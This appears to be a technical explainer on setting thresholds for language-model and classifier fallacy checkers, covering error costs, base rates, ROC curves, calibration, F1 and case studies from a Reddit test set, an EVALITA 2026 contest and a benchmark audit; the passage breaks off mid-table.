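# Choosing thresholds for fallacy checkers: error costs, base rates and intended use

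## Two kinds of error and what a threshold does

A fallacy checker is a program, usually a language model or a trained classifier, that scores how likely an argument is to contain an error of reasoning. Whoever runs it picks a threshold, and the program flags every argument that scores at or above it. The flag can be advice, which a reader may heed or ignore. It can be a penalty in training, which lowers the reward a language model gets for an argument so that the model learns to write fewer of that kind. Or it can be a gate, which blocks the text or sends it back for rewriting before anyone reads it. The harm done by a mistaken flag or a missed fallacy depends on the use, so one threshold is unlikely to suit all three.

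Suppose someone argues that a region's summers will keep getting hotter because a named climatologist has concluded that they will. Someone else makes the same argument in the same words, but cites a talk-show host instead. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) uses a similar pair to show how close a fallacy can be to a sound argument. Both arguments follow the same argumentation scheme, a reusable pattern of everyday reasoning, called the appeal to expert opinion. The paper borrows its schemes from the philosopher Douglas Walton's catalogue, which attaches critical questions to each one. For expert opinion, these ask whether the person cited is a genuine expert, in the relevant field, speaking within their competence. The climatologist meets all these conditions, but the talk-show host fails the first. A checker that reacts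 to the phrase "has concluded that" will flag both arguments, correctly for the talk-show host but wrongly for the climatologist.

Singh and colleagues call the climatologist version "valid" in the datasets' sense, meaning that it commits no fallacy, and not in the logician's sense. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that merges earlier fallacy datasets, starts from a stricter definition, under which a fallacy is an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, that makes the climatologist argument a fallacy too, since climatologists can be wrong. Labellers also disagree about individual cases. Helwe and colleagues point out that one person may read a warning to use disinfectant against Covid-19 as sensible advice, while another, who knows that the virus does not spread through contaminated surfaces, reads it as an appeal to fear. An "error"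 is a case where the checker's output differs from somebody's label, so every error rate depends on how the labellers defined a fallacy and how they read each argument.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Once each argument is labeled fallacious or valid, a checker's decision has four possible outcomes. Flagging a fallacious argument is a true positive, and flagging a valid one is a false positive, or false alarm. Failing to flag a fallacious argument is a false negative, or miss, and leaving a valid one unflagged is a true negative.

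Two rates describe the checker. The true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of fallacious arguments that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of valid arguments that it flags. The difference between them, TPR − FPR, is Youden's index J, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss. J matters a good deal when a model has to learn from the flags. Neither rate depends on the base rate π, the share of all checked arguments that are fallacious.

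Someone who sees a flag usually wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this flag is right. The answer is the precision, the share of flagged arguments that really are fallacious, and it follows from the other quantities by Bayes' rule. Out of all arguments, a fraction π·TPR are fallacious and flagged, and a fraction (1 − π)·FPR are valid and flagged, so

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

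The table shows an invented checker that gives each of 1,000 arguments, 200 of them fallacious, one of five scores. The last three columns show the checker's rates when the threshold is set at that row's score, so that it flags the arguments in that row and every row above it.

| Score | Fallacious arguments | Valid arguments | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95 | 5 | 47.5% | 0.6% | 95% |
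| 0.60 | 30 | 20 | 62.5% | 3.1% | 83% |
| 0.40 | 20 | 30 | 72.5% | 6.9% | 72.5% |
| 0.30 | 18 | 42 | 81.5% | 12.1% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 37 | 703 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

With the threshold at 0.60, five flags in six are right (a precision of about 83%) when one argument in five is fallacious. If the base rate falls to 5% while the TPR stays at 62.5% and the FPR at 3.1%, precision drops to about 51%. At a base rate of 1%, it drops to about 17%.

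### Moving the threshold and improving the checker

The TPR and the FPR rise together down the table because lowering the threshold catches more fallacies but also flags more valid arguments. Each threshold gives one pair of rates, called an operating point. Plotting these pairs with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. As Provost and Fawcett describe in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, a checker that never flags anything sits in the lower left corner of the plot, one that always flags sits in the upper right, a perfect one sits in the upper left, and one that guesses at random sits on the diagonal.

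Changing the threshold moves the operating point along this curve. Reducing misses and false alarms at the same time requires a checker whose curve lies further to the upper left, which might come from better training data or a stronger underlying model. Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Better Decisions through Science*, make a similar distinction for diagnosis in general, between methods that make decisions correct more often and methods that keep the detection of true cases from producing too many false alarms. A poor checker with a well-chosen threshold may still do less damage than a good one with a badly chosen threshold, as the error costs below show.

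Two checkers' curves can cross, so one may be better at very low false-positive rates and the other better everywhere else. Provost and Fawcett therefore warn against choosing a single "best" classifier before knowing the conditions it will work under.

### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that the argument at hand is fallacious. Write C_FP for the cost of flagging a valid argument and C_FN for the cost of passing a fallacious one, and suppose for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging goes wrong only if the argument is valid, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·C_FP. Passing goes wrong only if the argument is fallacious, so its expected cost is p·C_FN. Flagging is therefore at least as cheap as passing when

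(1 − p)·C_FP ≤ p·C_FN

Adding p·C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ p·(C_FP + C_FN), and dividing gives the rule:

flag when p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for any decision between two classes. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so multiplying both by ten would not change the threshold.

Take a false alarm that costs a quarter as much as a miss. That might describe advice to a reader who can dismiss a wrong flag at a glance. The threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Now take a false alarm that costs nine times as much as a miss, as it might for a gate that suppresses good answers which people needed. The threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. (Both ratios are illustrations; nobody measured them.)

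With a threshold of 0.2, the invented checker will flag arguments that score 0.30, even though 70% of them are valid. This is justified because missing the other 30% would do more harm than wrongly flagging the 70%. Elkan gives the parallel case of a bank, for which it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The next table gives the total cost of each setting on the same 1,000 arguments. Its last two columns show accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, and F1, a summary score explained later.

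| Lowest score flagged | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a false alarm is 1 and a miss 4 | Cost if a false alarm is 9 and a miss 1 | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags at all | 200 | 0 | 800 | 200 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 105 | 5 | 425 | **150** | 89% | 0.633 |
| 0.60 | 75 | 25 | 325 | 300 | **90%** | 0.714 |
| 0.40 | 55 | 55 | 275 | 550 | 89% | **0.725** |
| 0.30 | 37 | 97 | **245** | 910 | 86.6% | 0.709 |
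| 0.05 (everything) | 0 | 800 | 800 | 7,200 | 20% | 0.333 |

The thresholds with the lowest error costs are the ones the rule gives. When false alarms have a low cost, the best threshold flags everything scored 0.30 or higher, and when they have a high cost, it flags only the highest-scoring group. Using the first threshold in the second case would result in an error cost of 910, compared with 200 if the checker were switched off.

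Elkan's general version drops the assumption that correct decisions have no cost. Each of the four outcomes has its own cost, and the threshold becomes (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP), where C_TN and C_TP are the costs of a correct pass and a correct flag. If reading even a justified flag takes up a reader's time, C_TP is above zero and the threshold goes up a little. Elkan also warns that all four costs must be measured against the same baseline, which is easy to get wrong when assigning costs to a gate. Suppose that delivering a valid answer is worth 1 and delivering a fallacious one does harm of 4, both measured against delivering nothing. The threshold is then 0.2. Someone who credits the gate with 1 for each valid answer it delivers, and also subtracts 1 for each valid answer it blocks, has counted the same loss twice and gets 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33.

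### The best point on the curve

The cost rule handles one argument at a time. For a whole stream of arguments, the expected cost per argument at a given operating point is

π(1 − TPR)·C_FN + (1 − π)·FPR·C_FP

The first term is the share of arguments that are missed fallacies, multiplied by the weight of a miss. The second is the share that are false alarms, multiplied by the weight of a false alarm. With the threshold at 0.30 in the first case, where a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm, the sum is 0.2 × 0.185 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.121 × 1, or 0.245 per argument, which agrees with the table.

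At the best point a tiny move along the ROC curve no longer lowers this cost. A small gain in TPR saves π·C_FN times that gain, and the small rise in FPR that comes with it costs (1 − π)·C_FP times that rise. Setting the two equal gives the slope of the curve at the best point:

slope = ((1 − π)/π) · (C_FP/C_FN)

Provost and Fawcett give an example with five negative cases for every positive one. If the two errors are equally bad, the best point on the ROC curve is where the slope is 5, on the steep early part, where the classifier flags few cases. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the best point is where the slope is 1/5, far along the flat part, where the classifier flags many cases.

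The cost rule and the slope condition are supposed to pick out the same threshold, but only the slope condition includes the base rate as a separate term, because the cost rule uses p, which already accounts for it. An argument's probability of being fallacious depends both on what the checker found in it and on how common fallacies are where it came from. The TPR and the FPR don't reflect how common fallacies are, so the slope condition has to include the base rate separately. In the invented example, the stretch of curve that the 0.60 group contributes has a slope of (0.60/0.40) × (0.80/0.20) = 6. With equal costs the required slope is 4, so flagging the group is worthwhile. If the base rate fell to 5%, the required slope would be 19, and flagging that group would no longer be worthwhile.

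All this assumes that somebody can state the cost of each kind of error. Often nobody can do so precisely, or at all, as Provost and Fawcett concede. They describe a fallback, the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which sets the highest tolerable false-positive rate and takes the highest TPR available under that limit. With a limit of 5%, the invented checker would run at 0.60. The limit still implies a cost for each kind of error, though the person who sets it never has to state those costs.

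### What accuracy and F1 assume about costs

Many developers set a threshold by trying several and keeping the one that scores best on a test set. This procedure implies a cost ratio between false alarms and missed fallacies, even if no one chose that ratio.

Accuracy weights all errors equally. Maximising it is equivalent to applying the cost rule with C_FP equal to C_FN, which gives a threshold of 0.5. In the table above, the most accurate setting accordingly flags the 0.60 group and passes the 0.40 group. Elkan observes that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximise accuracy and so have this threshold built in. Accuracy is also a weak guide when fallacies are rare. Provost and Fawcett note that when valid cases outnumber the others by 999 to 1, a rule that calls every case valid is 99.9% accurate but catches none of the others.

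F1 is the usual measure when one class is rare. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The formula leaves out true negatives. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if the scores are true probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 attainable. The invented checker's best F1 is 0.725, and half of that is 0.3625. This agrees with its best setting, which flags the 0.40 group and passes the 0.30 group.

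With a threshold of F1/2, the cost rule implies that a false alarm counts F1/(2 − F1) times as much as a miss. That ratio is 0.57 for the invented checker and 0.25 for a weaker checker whose best F1 is 0.4, so false alarms count for less when the checker is worse. This is hard to defend for any of the uses described here, where a wrong flag does the same harm whichever program produced it. At the extreme, as Lipton and colleagues show, a classifier that has learned nothing maximises F1 by flagging everything. An item's label can also depend on the rest of its batch. An item with a probability of 0.1 is labelled positive if that is the highest probability in the batch, but negative in a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5.

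The threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1, so it cannot exceed 0.5. Tuning for F1 therefore never weights a false alarm more heavily than a miss. That may be harmless for a hint shown to readers, but a gate needs a threshold of 0.9 if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, and tuning for F1 cannot produce one that high.

### Calibration

The cost rule compares a threshold with a probability, but a checker's score may not be a probability. Scores are calibrated if they match the proportion of arguments that are fallacious, so that about 70% of arguments scoring about 0.7 are fallacious, for example. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) uses the equivalent definition for language models that choose among fixed answers. It defines a model's confidence as the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives. For a model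 asked whether an argument is fallacious, the obvious score is the probability of "yes", so a "no" with a confidence of 0.8 means a score of 0.2.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), on fast decision models, explains that when scores run too high, the effective threshold shifts and the decision-maker acts too often. Suppose wrongly blocking an argument costs 9, letting a fallacious one through costs 1, and only 70% of the arguments scoring 0.9 are fallacious. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 still blocks them all, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 each, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for letting them through.

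Errors of this size do occur. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test on 490 pairs of answers in which a language model stated the probability that the first answer was better. Where the stated probability averaged 0.69, the first answer won 46% of the time, and where it averaged 0.88, the first answer won 76% of the time. Probabilities taken from the model's output tokens were less accurate, with a mean error of 0.27 compared with 0.12 for stated probabilities. Where the token probabilities averaged 0.03, the first answer won 31% of the time. These figures may not apply to finding fallacies, which is a different task from picking the better of two answers. But if a checker gave a probability of 0.03 to arguments that had a 31% chance of being fallacious, it would pass arguments that a threshold of 0.2 was meant to catch.

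The paper recommends asking the model for an explicit probability, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites work in which stated confidence had a near-chance correlation with accuracy. The disagreement probably reflects differences in models, prompts and tasks, so it is safer to test one's own checker on labelled arguments of the kind it will assess.

A calibration test sorts the arguments into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share that is fallacious. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which trains a small model to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer, applies this test and then a common repair, temperature scaling. Temperature scaling converts each score to log-odds, divides by a constant and converts back. A constant above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. The paper found its scores fairly well calibrated at first and nearly perfectly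 calibrated after dividing the log-odds by 1.75, which turns a score of 0.95 into about 0.84. Because temperature scaling keeps the arguments in the same order, it changes only which threshold corresponds to each point on the ROC curve, not the curve itself.

### When the base rate changes

Even a well-calibrated score is reliable only for the mix of arguments used to calibrate it. Developers often train and test checkers on data where fallacies are far more common than in ordinary text, so the scores are too high in ordinary use.

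Take a score of 0.9, calibrated on a collection in which half the arguments are fallacious. Among arguments with that score there are nine fallacious ones for every valid one. Now move to a place where 5% of arguments are fallacious, so that valid arguments outnumber fallacious ones 19 to 1. For the same nine fallacious arguments there are now 19 valid ones with that score, and the probability is 9/(9 + 19), about 0.32. In general, with π for the old base rate and π′ for the new one,

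new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

where the odds are p/(1 − p). Elkan proved an equivalent formula in the same 2001 paper, and his practical advice fits with it: train on the data as they come, and work out the decision afterwards from the probabilities, instead of rebalancing the training set to force a threshold.

One can also leave the scores uncorrected and move the threshold instead. In the example, a cost-based threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.83 on the uncorrected scale, and a threshold of 0.9 becomes 0.994. A gate that kept its threshold at 0.9 would block some arguments that are twice as likely to be valid as fallacious. Few checkers have scores precise enough to distinguish 0.994 from 0.98, so at such a high threshold it may be better to flag nothing.

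The correction assumes that only the mix of fallacious and valid arguments has changed, and that the new arguments of each kind resemble the old ones. With fallacies, this assumption can fail badly. Singh and colleagues found that a classifier flagged 16.6% of one benchmark's own valid arguments, but 58.9% of the valid arguments they had a language model write on the same schemes as the fallacies. The false-positive rate may also differ on a site where people often cite real experts. If it does, adjusting for π won't correct the scores, and the operator has to label some arguments from that site and calibrate again.

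## Three hundred Reddit arguments: what the same checker is worth at different base rates

In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) ran several fallacy checkers on the same 300 arguments and published their error rates. Singh chose an even split of fallacious and valid arguments, so the published precision figures hold only where half of all arguments are fallacious. The true-positive and false-positive rates can be applied at other base rates, as long as the arguments are similar.

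### The test arguments and the training pairs

Most of the arguments came from Reddit threads from 2023 to 2025, in forums such as r/changemyview and r/DebateReligion. Singh found them by searching for keywords such as "ad hominem" and "is this a fallacy?", paraphrased them lightly and added some examples from educational sites. Roughly 90 of the valid arguments (about 60%) contain phrases that often accompany fallacies, such as "experts say" or "therefore". One such argument cites studies showing that exercise is good for the heart and concludes that the writer should go to the gym more often.

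Two annotators independently labelled 60 of the arguments and agreed on 88.3% of them. One of their disagreements was over the argument that Sally must be an atheist because she doesn't believe in God. One annotator read it as a false dilemma that leaves out agnosticism, while the other read it as a statement of what "atheist" means.

Singh's own checker was DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model small enough to retrain with little compute. The first version was trained only on CoCoLoFa, a collection of 7,706 news comments that crowd workers wrote with a language model's help. On the 300 arguments, it caught 126 of the 150 fallacies but also flagged 96 of the 150 valid arguments, including the one about the gym.

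To correct this, Singh had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of arguments, one valid and one fallacious, and keep the two as similar as possible. In one pair, both arguments start from a man who hasn't eaten for 12 hours. The valid one concludes that he is probably hungry, and the fallacious one that he must be a terrible guitar player. Both contain the word "so", so it no longer helps a classifier tell them apart. Other pairs are less closely matched. In one, a plant dies from lack of sunlight in the valid version and shortly after someone plays rock music in the fallacious version, so a classifier could still use many differences in wording. Two raters who checked 50 pairs disagreed on 16 of the 100 labels.

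The pairs still helped. Singh retrained the classifier on CoCoLoFa plus three copies of each pair, and its FPR on the 300 arguments fell from 64.0% to 26.7% while its TPR rose from 84.0% to 95.3%. On CoCoLoFa's own test set, F1 went from 86.2% to 86.6%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have seen almost no change. Singh trained each version only once, and a different random seed would give somewhat different rates. That variation probably doesn't explain a 37-point drop in FPR, but it could explain a difference of a few points between two versions.

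### What moved the curve

Singh also gave the 300 arguments to two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Llama-3.3-70B, using three prompts. The plain prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether the argument has a logical fallacy. The tuned prompt includes short definitions of "VALID" and "FALLACY" and instructs the model to classify the argument as one or the other, answering in one word. The third prompt starts with four worked examples.

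| Checker | Fallacies caught (of 150) | Valid arguments flagged (of 150) | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, CoCoLoFa only | 126 | 96 | 84.0% | 64.0% | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa, one copy of each pair | 150 | 54 | 100% | 36.0% | 0.64 |
| DeBERTa, three copies of each pair | 143 | 40 | 95.3% | 26.7% | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain prompt | 148 | 81 | 98.7% | 54.0% | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four examples | 148 | 31 | 98.7% | 20.7% | 0.78 |
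| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned prompt | 147 | 14 | 98.0% | 9.3% | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, plain prompt | 150 | 111 | 100% | 74.0% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, four examples | 149 | 51 | 99.3% | 34.0% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, tuned prompt | 148 | 28 | 98.7% | 18.7% | 0.80 |

The retrained classifier has a higher TPR and a lower FPR than the original. No change to the original's threshold could have produced both improvements, so the new training data changed the ROC curve.

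The evidence about prompts is less clear. With the tuned prompt, Llama-3.1-8B made 67 fewer false alarms than with the plain one and missed one more fallacy. A stricter threshold could have had the same effect if the plain prompt's scores already ranked nearly all the fallacies above those 67 valid arguments. Singh recorded only the model's answers, not its scores, so we can't tell whether the tuned prompt produced a better curve or a different point on the same one. Either way, an operator who sees only "yes" or "no" can adjust the checker only by rewording the prompt.

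With the tuned prompt, Llama-3.1-8B caught more fallacies and raised fewer false alarms than the retrained classifier. Singh argues for the classifier because it needs no prompt and nobody can control how users phrase their questions. That is a fair point about a chatbot, but the operator of a fallacy checker writes the prompt once and users never see it, and the tuned prompt is only a few lines long. A small change of wording took the FPR from 9.3% to 54.0%, so an operator should measure the FPR and the share of fallacies caught again after any change to the prompt.

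The 70B model made more false alarms than the 8B model with every prompt. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but some still over-flag. When Singh and colleagues used a prompt that asked for the type of fallacy, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 24.1% of CoCoLoFa's ordinary valid arguments and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 53.9%.

The version trained with three copies of each training pair made 14 fewer false alarms than the version with one copy, but missed 7 more fallacies. Singh preferred the three-copy version as the best balance, which is right on this evenly split set if a false alarm is more than half as bad as a miss. At a base rate of 5%, valid arguments are so much more common that the three-copy version is better if a false alarm is more than about a fortieth as bad as a miss.

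### Scores bunched near certainty

The retrained classifier gave its answer an average probability of 99.3% on the arguments it judged correctly. The fallacies it caught therefore scored close to 1 and the valid arguments it passed scored close to 0, so moving the threshold between those scores will have little effect on these arguments. Over the 253 correct answers, the total shortfall from certainty was 253 × 0.007, or about 1.8. Each answer with a confidence below 0.9 adds more than 0.1 to that total, so there can be at most 17 of them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would therefore lose no more than 17 of the 143 correct flags.

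We don't know how many of the 40 false alarms a higher threshold would remove, because the average score covers only correct answers. If those valid arguments scored about 0.7, a threshold of 0.9 would remove most of them and lose few real fallacies. If they scored 0.99 like the real fallacies, it would remove hardly any, and the operator would have to look for a useful setting between 0.99 and 1. Singh released the model, so anyone can check by listing the scores of its mistakes.

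The scores are certainly too confident for this set of arguments. The classifier was right 84.3% of the time, but even if it had given each wrong answer a probability of only 50%, the lowest possible when choosing between two labels, its average confidence would have been about 91.6%. An operator should therefore recalibrate the scores before comparing them with a cost-based threshold. Temperature scaling would spread the scores out but not reorder them. Storing the log-odds also helps, because rounding to two decimals turns both 0.996 and 0.9999 into 1.00 and loses their order.

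### Precision at lower base rates

If 5% of 10,000 arguments are fallacious, 500 are fallacious and 9,500 are valid. Llama-3.1-8B with the tuned prompt correctly flags 98.0% of the fallacious arguments, or 490, and wrongly flags 9.33% of the valid ones, or about 887. Its precision is 490/(490 + 887), or about 36%. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Checker | Precision at a base rate of 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
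|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, CoCoLoFa only | 57% | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| DeBERTa, three copies of each pair | 78% | 47% | 16% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain prompt | 65% | 31% | 9% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned prompt | 91% | 72% | 36% | 10% |

The first column comes from Singh's measurements, and the others are calculated using the same TPR and FPR but different base rates. At a base rate of 20%, most of the tuned Llama's flags are still right. At 5%, nearly two in three are wrong, even though the model classifies each argument the same way.

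At low base rates, small differences in FPR change precision a lot, and 150 valid arguments are too few to measure FPR closely. Fourteen false alarms out of 150 give a 95% interval for the true FPR of about 5.6% to 15.1%. At a base rate of 5%, that range corresponds to a precision between about 26% and 48% for the tuned Llama. A gate that needs an FPR below 1% would be even harder to test on this set, because a checker with no false alarms in 150 valid arguments could still have a true FPR of 2%.

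The choice of valid arguments probably matters more than chance. Singh deliberately included many that look like fallacies, and these may be rarer in ordinary text. Suppose that all 14 false alarms came from the roughly 90 arguments of this kind, and that they make up only a tenth of the valid arguments in another setting. The FPR there would be about 1.6%, and precision at a 5% base rate would be 77% instead of 36%. Neither assumption is based on measurement. The FPR could just as well be higher than Singh's on a forum where people often argue about evidence and expertise.

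### The break-even cost ratio

Low precision doesn't make a checker useless if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. To see where the limit lies, compare its cost with the cost of having no checker. Without one, every fallacy gets through, at a cost per argument of

π·C_FN

With the checker, the earlier formula for the expected cost of an operating point applies:

π(1 − TPR)·C_FN + (1 − π)·FPR·C_FP

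The checker is worth using if the second cost is lower than the first. Subtracting π(1 − TPR)·C_FN from both sides leaves (1 − π)·FPR·C_FP < π·TPR·C_FN, and dividing gives

C_FP/C_FN < π·TPR / ((1 − π)·FPR)

The right-hand side is the break-even cost ratio, which is also the number of correct flags per false alarm. For the tuned Llama at a base rate of 5%, it is (0.05 × 0.98)/(0.95 × 0.0933), or about 0.55. At that base rate, the model is worth using only if a false alarm is less than about 0.55 times as bad as a miss.

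| Checker | Break-even ratio at a base rate of 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, CoCoLoFa only | 1.3 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, three copies of each pair | 3.6 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain prompt | 1.8 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned prompt | 10.5 | 2.6 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

Under the earlier illustrative cost ratio in which a false alarm is a quarter as bad as a miss, the tuned Llama is worth using wherever more than about 2.3% of arguments are fallacious, while the retrained DeBERTa needs a base rate above about 6.5%. Under the other ratio, in which a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the tuned Llama needs a base rate above about 46%. At this operating point, a gate with that second cost ratio would do more harm than good almost anywhere people argue in good faith. A stricter operating point might still be worthwhile, but nobody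 has published one for this model.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, connect this comparison to net benefit, a measure that medical researchers use to decide whether a test is worth acting on:

net benefit = π·TPR − (1 − π)·FPR·τ/(1 − τ)

When scores are calibrated and the decision threshold τ is the best one for the error costs, τ/(1 − τ) equals C_FP/C_FN, and setting the net benefit to zero gives the break-even ratio again. Net benefit also shows how much a checker helps or harms. At a base rate of 5%, with a false alarm counted as a quarter as bad as a miss, the tuned Llama's net benefit over 1,000 arguments is 49 − 88.7 × 0.25, or about 27. That is as good as catching 27 of the 50 fallacies with no false alarms. The retrained DeBERTa's net benefit is about −16, so readers would be better off without it.

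Accuracy treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, which is a cost ratio of 1, as Flores and colleagues also point out. On Singh's test set, a program that never flags anything would be 50% accurate, and all nine checkers beat it. At a base rate of 5%, that program is 95% accurate and the tuned Llama 91%. Someone who judged by accuracy would switch the Llama off, which is a mistake if a false alarm is a quarter as bad as a miss.

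When an operator can't name one cost ratio, Flores and colleagues recommend averaging the losses over a range of plausible ones. Sometimes this averaging is unnecessary. If everyone involved agrees that a false alarm is between a tenth and a half as bad as a miss, the tuned Llama is worth using at a 5% base rate whatever the exact figure, although the uncertainty in its FPR makes this doubtful near the upper end of that range.

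### Thresholds chosen for F1 at EVALITA 2026

EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology, included a fallacy-detection contest in 2026. The contest used 1,440 Twitter posts about migration, climate change and public health, in which two annotators separately marked fallacies of 20 types (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026, *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026*). Systems had to list the types in each post, and the organisers ranked them by F1 pooled over all types.

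*Label at FadeIT* (Labruna and Papadopulos, 2026) describes an entry that used separate thresholds for each fallacy type. The system prompted the language model Gemma-3-12B to discuss whether a post contained a given fallacy and then score its presence from 1 to 10. For each type and each annotator, the threshold was the one with the highest F1 on the training posts. Separate thresholds make sense for these scores because a 6 for slippery slope may not mean the same as a 6 for name calling. Labruna and Papadopulos also entered a small trained classifier that used the same scores, the post's topic and some summary statistics.

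| Entry | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold for each type | 27.6% | 68.1% | 39.3% |
| Trained classifier | 52.8% | 30.9% | 39.0% |

The separate thresholds gave the entry the highest recall in the contest, but it ranked 12th of 15. The winner's F1 was 56.4%, and one of the organisers' baselines, which used a fixed threshold of 0.7, also beat the entry with 44.8%. The entry did better on rare fallacies. When Ramponi and Tonelli averaged F1 over the fallacy types, counting each equally, the entry scored 29.0% and the trained classifier 10.3%. Labruna and Papadopulos report a much smaller gap, 33.4% against 30.9%.

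The two entries in the table are practically tied on the contest's measure, but they would be very different to use. For every 100 fallacy labels that the annotators assigned, the threshold entry finds about 68 and adds about 179 wrong ones, while the trained classifier finds about 31 and adds about 28. Switching from the classifier to the thresholds therefore gains 37 correct labels but adds 151 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a false alarm does less than about a quarter as much harm as a miss. The entries score almost the same because F1, at a score of 39%, weights a false alarm at 0.24 of a miss, though nobody at EVALITA chose that weight.

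Tuning each type separately makes the hidden weights differ between types. *MALTO at FadeIT* (Salami, Rodia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that came second using one threshold for all types, and reports an F1 of 71% for appeals to emotion and 20% for slippery slopes. If those were the best scores attainable, tuning each type for F1 would treat a false alarm as 0.55 times as bad as a miss for appeals to emotion, but only 0.11 times as bad for slippery slopes. Wrongly accusing someone of a slippery slope would count a fifth as much as wrongly accusing them of an appeal to emotion, only because the program is worse at detecting slippery slopes.

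Choosing by cost would take little extra work. Labruna and Papadopulos already had scores and labels for every type, so they could have used the same search to find the threshold with the lowest total cost for a given use. The rarest types would be a problem with either method. Salami and colleagues report that the first annotator marked only 10 posts as circular reasoning and the second only 6, and a threshold fitted to so few examples depends mostly on which posts were in the training set.

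## The Scheme Foils audit: error rates depend on which valid arguments are tested

The false-positive rates in Singh's Reddit test probably depended on how many of the valid arguments looked like fallacies. In a September 2026 follow-up, Singh and two co-authors used Walton's argumentation schemes to define which valid arguments resemble a fallacy, and found that four benchmarks contain almost no such arguments.

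### Schemes and critical questions

*Breaking Down the Invisible Wall of Informal Fallacies in Online Discussions* (Sahai, Balalau and Horincar, 2021) lists three premises for the appeal to expert opinion: E is an expert in domain D, E asserts that A is true, and A belongs to D. These premises support the conclusion that A is plausibly true. The paper's sample critical questions are whether E is a reliable source and whether E's assertion is based on evidence.

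Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023), in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, wrote one valid and one fallacious argument for each of seven schemes. In their valid appeal to expert opinion, a professor of virology says that viruses can spread by sneezing. The fallacious one calls Stephen Hawking an expert on AI and cites his statement that AI could end the human race. Both arguments have the same form, so a checker needs the information that Hawking was a physicist to tell them apart. Labellers often lack the information they need too. Sahai and colleagues point out that many critical questions are not answered in the text because nobody in the discussion raised them.

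Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence gave their 14 arguments to GPT-4 and to RoBERTa, a smaller language model they had trained on labelled fallacies. When the models only had to say whether each argument was fallacious, RoBERTa caught six of the seven fallacies but flagged five of the seven valid arguments, while GPT-4 caught all seven fallacies and flagged two valid arguments. When GPT-4 had to name the type of fallacy or answer "none", it flagged five valid arguments. Seven arguments are too few to estimate a rate, but Singh and colleagues later found on a much larger set that the form of the question matters.

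### What the benchmarks count as valid

CoCoLoFa's valid class shows how a benchmark can end up without sound arguments that resemble fallacies. Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) assigned each crowd worker to write either a specific fallacy, out of eight, or a comment without fallacious logic. They did not ask for sound appeals to experts or well-supported generalisations, so most workers who had to avoid fallacies wrote something else.

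Two linguists rechecked 237 comments and found 12 in which workers had accidentally written arguments that looked like fallacies but used a scheme correctly. Yeh and colleagues decided against testing every comment with critical questions because the problem seemed rare and the work would have limited the size of the dataset. If those 12 comments kept their assigned fallacy labels, a classifier trained on them would learn to flag some correct uses of a scheme. The linguists also agreed poorly on which comments contained no fallacy, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

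In the audit by Singh and colleagues, two annotators sorted 183 "valid" items from four benchmarks. They looked for scheme-matched valid arguments, which correctly use a scheme that underlies one of the benchmark's fallacy types.

| Benchmark | Items | Scheme-matched valid arguments | Other genuine arguments | Not arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa (news comments) | 30 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
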